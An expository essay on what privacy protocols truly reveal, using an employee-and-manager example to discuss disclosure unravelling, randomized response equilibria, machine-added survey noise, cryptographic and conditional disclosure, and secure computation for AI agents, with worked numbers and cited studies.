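A proof that a program followed its privacy rule doesn't show how much the rule reveals. Bea has the same problem when Abe asks whether she is looking for another job. She can adopt a response protocol, a rule fixed before the question arrives that turns her secret and the question into an answer, a refusal or a random reply. The claims she can truthfully make to Abe about this protocol depend on how he interprets her replies and on what other employees do.

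The table compares four protocols in the case where Abe's prior is 0.3, he knows which protocol Bea uses, and everyone in her position follows it.

| Protocol | What Abe sees | His estimate that Bea is looking |
|---|---|---|
| Answer truthfully | "Yes" or "no" | 1 or 0 |
| Refuse all such questions | A refusal | 0.3 |
| Randomize, with the truth 3/4 of the time | "Yes" or "no" | 0.56 or 0.125 |
| Securely compute one agreed fact: Bea is looking and Abe would pay more to keep her | "Yes" or "no" | 1 after a "yes". After a "no", 0 if he would pay more and 0.3 if he wouldn't |

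Refusing to answer leaves Abe's estimate unchanged, so it looks safest, but employees may not keep refusing if some of them can prove something in their favour.

### When silence gives the answer away

Suppose instead that Abe asks about Bea's grade in a professional exam and bases her bonus on the grade he expects her to have. The possible grades are 90, 60 and 30, all equally common, and every employee has a certificate that nobody can forge.

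If everyone kept quiet, Abe would expect 60 on average, so employees with a 90 would do better to show their certificates. Once they do, anyone who keeps quiet must have a 60 or a 30. Abe then expects 45 from them, so employees with a 60 do better to show their certificates too. Abe can then work out that anyone still quiet has a 30.

Economists call this unravelling. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) traces it to separate 1981 papers by Grossman and Milgrom. Because of unravelling, refusing to answer protects Bea only if she would be equally likely to refuse whatever her secret was.

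Before she sits the exam, she could decide never to discuss her grades. This wouldn't change her expected bonus, which corresponds to a grade of 60 either way. But if she then gets a 90, keeping quiet lowers her bonus by the equivalent of 30 points. If people with a 90 give in and reveal their grades, everyone else's silence becomes evidence of a lower grade. A rule that binds the whole staff, such as a ban on showing certificates to managers, doesn't have this weakness.

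Several things can prevent or stop unravelling. For example, it never starts if nobody can prove their answers. An employee who isn't looking for another job can say so but can't prove it, so Bea's refusal to answer Abe's original question need not count against her.

Showing the certificate may also reduce an employee's payoff. If the reduction is equivalent to 10 points, employees with a 90 or a 60 still show it. At 20 points, there is an equilibrium in which only those with a 90 do. Abe then expects 45 from anyone who shows nothing, while an employee with a 60 would net only 40 by showing the certificate. In another equilibrium at 20 points, Abe assumes that anyone who shows nothing has a 30, and employees with a 60 do show it. If the reduction is more than 45 points, nobody shows a certificate.

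Finally, Abe may not know whether Bea has any evidence. Suppose half the employees have lost their certificates, regardless of grade. Employees with a 90 or a 60 who still have their certificates show them. The silent group then contains everyone with a 30 and half of the others, so Abe expects its average grade to be 52.5. An employee with a 30 who still has her certificate gains 22.5 points by hiding it, and Abe underestimates employees with a 90 who lost theirs by 37.5 points.

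### Randomized response when people can disobey the coin

Abe's estimates in the table's third row are right only if employees follow their coin flips, and whether they will is a question about equilibrium.

Suppose Bea's loss equals Abe's estimate of the probability that she is looking, so she loses 0.3 if he stays at his prior and 1 if he becomes certain. She dislikes cheating, so she loses another 0.6 if she gives a reply other than the one the rules call for. If Abe asks directly and Bea is looking, she lies. Even if everyone else who is looking lied too, a "no" would leave his estimate at 0.3, while an honest "yes" would raise it to 1. Honesty would therefore add 0.7 to her loss, which is more than the 0.6 she loses by lying.

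With the coins, a "yes" leaves Abe at 0.56 and a "no" leaves him at 0.125. The difference is 0.44, which is less than 0.6, so everyone following the coins is an equilibrium.

It isn't the only equilibrium. If everyone says "no" whatever the coins show, and Abe takes a "yes" as proof, nobody gains by saying "yes".

There are also equilibria in between. Employees who aren't looking sometimes get coins that require a false "yes". Suppose they disobey those coins 47% of the time, while employees who are looking always follow theirs. Abe's estimate is then 0.71 after a "yes" and 0.11 after a "no". The difference is exactly 0.6, so employees required to give a false "yes" are willing either to obey or to disobey.

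This equilibrium harms both sides. About 32% of the replies are "yes", so the usual correction gives an estimate that 13% of employees are looking, when the true figure is 30%. Employees who follow their coins also lose some privacy, because a "yes" is now 5.7 times as likely from an employee who is looking as from one who isn't, instead of 3 times. Bea's coins haven't changed, but they protect her less because other people ignore theirs.

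*Eliciting private information with noise* (Blume, Lai and Lim, 2019) analyses randomized response as a game and tests it in the laboratory. *Mediated Talk* (Blume, Lai and Lim, 2024) summarizes the design. Like Bea, the subjects lost by looking suspicious and gained by telling the truth. The experimenters set the reward for honesty too low to make it worthwhile under direct questioning but high enough under randomized response.

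Subjects told the truth more often with randomized response, even when the truth made them look worse. But their behaviour fitted equilibria like the last one, in which replies carry information and some people still cheat, better than full honesty. Blume and colleagues conclude that an analyst can't safely estimate how common a trait is by assuming that everyone follows the procedure.

*When and why randomized response techniques (fail to) elicit the truth* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2018) found in nine experiments that the noise randomized response adds to survey answers can make people worry that others will read an innocent reply as an admission. As a result, the technique sometimes produced lower estimates than direct questions did.

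### Letting a machine add the noise

Randomized response does worse still if people have no preference for honesty. *Secure Survey Design in Organizations* (Chassang and Zehnder, 2024) studies employees who might report a manager but fear retaliation. In theory, randomized response then works no better than a direct question. Employees whose coins call for a false accusation ignore the coins, so any accusation must be real, and employees with real accusations stop making them too. In laboratory experiments, randomized response did better than the theory predicts, but play moved to the predicted equilibrium when subjects could learn from other people's experience. The technique may therefore work in a single survey but fail in one that a firm repeats every year.

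The remedy is to have a machine do the randomizing instead of the respondent. Suppose Bea types her true answer and the machine reverses it one time in four. Nobody then has to say anything false. If everyone typed "no", a quarter of the recorded replies would still be "yes", and Abe would learn nothing from them. If Bea were looking, she would then have nothing to fear from answering honestly, so the equilibrium in which everyone says "no" disappears. If the others are honest, a false "no" lowers the chance that Bea's recorded reply is "yes" from 3/4 to 1/4. This reduces her expected loss by half of 0.44, or 0.22, far less than the 0.6 she loses by lying.

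She still needs some reason to be honest. With no cost of lying, even 0.22 would be enough to make her type "no".

Noise from a third party can also help someone who wants to reveal a little. Blume and colleagues give an example with two equally likely states of the world. A sender knows the state, and a receiver acts on what she says. If she says nothing, she gets 2 and he gets 7. If she reveals everything, she gets 0 and he gets 10. If her message is right two times in three, on average she gets 4.33 and he gets 7.33.

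She can't produce that message by herself. Once he expects errors, she does better by always telling the truth. He works this out, and her payoff returns to 0. If a mediator adds the errors, she gets 4.33 by telling the mediator the truth and 3.67 by lying.

Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, tested machine-added noise in a phone survey of 2,245 workers at two garment factories in Bangladesh. For some workers, the survey automatically recorded a random subset of replies as complaints, whatever the worker had said. The table compares these workers' reporting rates, corrected for the automatic complaints, with the rates under direct questioning.

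| Behaviour by the worker's supervisor | Reported when asked directly | Increase with automatic complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 45% |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 271% |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 290% |

Suppose the computer records a complaint for 200 of 1,000 workers at random, and 50 of the 1,000 report harassment. About 10 of those 50 are already among the 200, so the file contains about 240 complaints. A manager who steals the file can be only about 21% sure that a listed worker really complained. Someone who knows the rate of automatic complaints can still estimate the true share of workers who complained, which is (24% − 20%) / 80% = 5%.

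This protects only workers who answer "yes". A recorded "no" proves that the worker said "no", so the design isn't differentially private for any finite ε. That does little harm when only complaints could put workers at risk, but the design would not suit a question where either answer could.

Boudreau and colleagues also consider fixing the number of automatic complaints in each team, which makes the statistics more precise but gives people who complain less deniability. A manager who knows that exactly one complaint per team is automatic and sees two can infer that at least one is real.

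### Keeping the result from the respondent

If a machine adds the noise, people have to trust the machine. Ambainis, Jakobsson and Lipmaa (2003), in *Cryptographic Randomized Response Techniques*, replace the machine with a protocol between the respondent and the interviewer. They were worried about opinion polls, where people can gain by cheating because voters may drift towards whoever is ahead.

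Suppose two candidates, A and B, are tied. If B's supporters follow their coins and A's supporters always say "A", then 62.5% of the replies are "A". The usual correction then estimates A's support at 75%.

A respondent might also cheat by quitting. If Bea could see that her reply was about to come out wrong, she could break off the call and blame the connection. Ambainis and colleagues therefore make sure that she never learns what the interviewer sees. With odds of 3/4, it can work like this:

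1. Bea prepares four digital envelopes (commitments). Three hold her true answer and one holds the opposite, in random order.
2. She proves in zero knowledge that each envelope holds a "yes" or a "no", and that the number of "yes" envelopes is either three or one. The proof doesn't reveal which.
3. Abe picks an envelope at random and learns its contents by oblivious transfer, so he learns nothing about the other three and Bea doesn't learn which one he picked.

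Abe gets the respondent's true answer with probability 3/4. She doesn't know the result of the random draw, so if she quits the protocol early, her decision can't depend on it. Her privacy holds even if Abe has unlimited computing power. His assurance that the odds are right depends on her lacking the computing power to break the commitments.

Ambainis and colleagues call this strong security. They also describe more efficient versions that do not prevent a respondent from halting selectively, and suggest starting with one of those and switching to the strongly secure protocol if suspiciously many people halt. As with any secure protocol, people can still refuse to take part or enter a false answer.

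### Disclosure on agreed terms

The fourth protocol tells Abe that Bea is looking for another job, but only if he would pay more to keep her. As with the office move, Abe can lie about this to find out her answer, so his offer must be binding. To get the raise, Bea can pretend to be looking, so she must show proof, such as a signed offer from another firm.

DiGiovanni and Clifton study a general model of such arrangements, in which each player submits a device that examines the other players' devices, then decides what to disclose and how to act. Disclosure is verifiable, so a player can withhold their type but not fake it.

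One of their examples, with numbers I have added, shows why ordinary disclosure may not be enough. Two countries dispute a territory worth 1, and a war would cost each of them 0.1. Country 2 wins with probability 0.7 if its army is strong and 0.3 if it is weak. Country 1 thinks there is a 25% chance that Country 2 is strong, and makes a single offer. A weak Country 2 accepts a share of 0.2, while a strong one accepts no less than 0.6. Offering 0.2 gives Country 1 an average payoff of 0.65, and offering 0.6 gives it only 0.4, so it offers 0.2 and there is a 25% chance of war.

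A strong Country 2 could admit inspectors to prove its strength. But it would then get an offer of 0.6, no better than its payoff from war. The inspectors would also learn where its defences are weakest, and a surprise attack there would lower its payoff by a further 0.2. So it keeps them out, and unravelling fails.

Conditional devices let Country 2 admit inspectors on the condition that Country 1's device rules out a surprise attack and commits to offering 0.7 to a strong opponent and 0.2 to a weak one. A strong Country 2 then gets 0.7 instead of 0.6, and Country 1 gets 0.3 instead of 0.2.

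DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that an outcome can be an equilibrium of such a game exactly when it meets two conditions. Some joint plan must be able to produce it, and every type of every player must expect at least the payoff they would get if the others minimized that payoff without revealing their own types. Efficient outcomes, in which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses, can be equilibria if they meet these conditions. Without verifiable disclosure, it would also have to be true that nobody could gain by lying about their type, and in some bargaining problems this requirement rules out every efficient outcome.

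The devices in the proof work only if the other players use exactly the specified devices. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also build a program that simulates the other players' programs, and discloses and cooperates if they do. To keep the programs from simulating one another forever, each one cooperates unconditionally with a small probability. If that probability is 1%, a player can gain at most about 2% of the highest payoff in the game by cheating.

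All of this requires players to see one another's programs and to know that those programs actually make the decisions. DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote in 2023 that neither human institutions nor AI systems had that ability. Showing a program may also expose the secret it is supposed to protect, unless its owner can show the program without the secret. Human players would need binding contracts instead, and a contract in which Abe promises not to hold something against Bea is hard to enforce when he can give another reason for passing her over.

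### Programs that delete what they have seen

Sellers of ideas have a similar problem. An investor won't pay for an invention without seeing it, and after seeing it has no need to pay. *NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes that each side send an AI agent into a trusted execution environment, which is hardware designed so that outsiders can't read or alter what runs inside. The seller's agent shows the invention to the investor's agent and they negotiate. If they agree, the hardware releases the invention and the payment together, and otherwise it deletes everything.

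Suppose an invention is worth $1 million with the investor's help and $400,000 without. If the investor could take the idea for free, the seller would disclose nothing and get $400,000. In the secure environment, the agents split the extra $600,000 equally, so the seller gets $700,000 and the investor $300,000.

Such hardware isn't perfectly secure, so Stephenson and colleagues divide the secret among several providers, any k of whom could rebuild it by colluding. If each provider's breach is detected with probability p and a provider who is caught loses C, the secret is safe as long as its value is at most

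k × C × (1 − (1 − p)^k) / (1 − p)^k.

With k = 3 and a penalty of $1 million, the limit is $21 million if p is 0.5, but only about $1.1 million if p is 0.1. A seller whose idea is worth more than the limit should disclose only a part worth no more than the limit.

Deletion also doesn't erase the result of the negotiation. An investor who learns that $500,000 was too little and comes back with $600,000 is narrowing down the seller's minimum, as Abe did with Bea's.

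### Who picks the question

The secret may also be a program. Suppose Abe will deal with Bea's software only if he is satisfied that it will keep its side of a bargain, but Bea doesn't want to show him the code. She can send it to him under fully homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on data that stay encrypted. Abe runs a checking program on the encrypted code, which produces a 1 or a 0 with his digital signature, still encrypted. Bea decrypts the result, sees that it contains only a single digit and a signature, and sends it back. The signature shows Abe that his own checker produced the digit.

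This limits how much Abe learns, but not what he learns about. Bea never sees the checker, which might test whether her software keeps promises or whether it would give in to a threat. She sees only a 1 or a 0 either way. She can truthfully say that each run reveals at most one bit, provided the signature has only one valid form. Otherwise Abe's checker could hide more of her code in the signature. She can't say that he learns only whether her software is trustworthy, because he chooses what to test, and ten runs could give him up to ten bits about whatever he chose.

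Bea and Abe could instead agree on the check and run it by secure computation, so that neither could secretly change it. But Bea might then write code to pass that particular check, and neither method proves that she will run the code she submitted.

A carefully chosen question can also reveal a third person's secret. *AgentCrypt* (Karthikeyan, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system for AI agents that handle private records, describes a manager, Alice, who may see her own salary and Bob's but not Charlie's. She asks for her own salary if Charlie earns more than $100,000, and for Bob's otherwise. She is entitled to see either figure, but she can tell from which one she gets whether Charlie earns more than $100,000.

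The system prevents this by encrypting each result so that only people entitled to see every input can read it. Approved calculations, such as industry averages, can have looser rules. In tests, the AI agents picked the right data and tools in just over 85% of cases. The agents' mistakes leaked nothing, because the encryption doesn't depend on their judgement.

### Claims and the assumptions behind them

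The table lists claims that Bea could make to Abe, or to herself, and what has to be true for each.

| Subject | Claim | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| The transcript | "The messages will show you nothing beyond the agreed result." | The protocol is secure against Abe and anyone working with him. With only two players, this usually means that his computing power is limited. |
| The transcript | "My refusal tells you nothing." | Employees refuse equally often whatever their secret, including those who would gain by speaking. |
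| The output | "My reply will multiply or divide your odds by at most three." | A machine adds the noise at ε = ln 3. If employees toss their own coins, all of them have to obey. |
| Coalitions | "My colleagues can't remove the noise by pooling what they know." | None of them knows the noise, and any secret shares that they hold are too few to rebuild it. The limit is weaker if their secrets go together with hers. |
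| Repeated questions | "Asking me again won't help you." | Bea repeats her earlier reply to the same question, and counts related questions from anyone who might compare notes with Abe against one total ε. |
| Honesty of the noise | "I can't see the draw or bias it." | The draw is cryptographic, as in Ambainis and colleagues' protocol, and Bea can't break the commitments. When a curator adds the noise, this takes a proof like those for verifiable differential privacy. |
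| Behaviour | "I have no reason to lie to you." | Lying would cost Bea more than it could gain her. Abe has to judge this from her situation, since nothing in the protocol shows it. |
| Behaviour | "I will tell you if you commit to matching the offer." | Abe's commitment is enforceable, and Bea can prove that she has the offer. |

All of them also assume that Bea chose her protocol without regard to her secret. If employees start randomizing only when they start looking for another job, Abe learns that Bea is looking when he sees her start randomizing.

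Several other claims sound similar, but none of these protocols supports them.

"What I told you is true" needs evidence from outside, because Bea may have entered anything.

"More noise means that you will learn less" can fail when people respond to the noise, as it did for the card issuer.

Bea cannot truthfully tell Abe "You will learn nothing about me" if her replies depend on her secret, as they do in every useful protocol. If she always refuses to answer, Abe learns nothing from her refusals, but he can still learn about her from other people.

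Answering can hurt even people with nothing to hide. With a prior of 0.3, Abe would promote Bea if he never asked. If he asks using randomized response, she loses the promotion one time in four even when she isn't looking.
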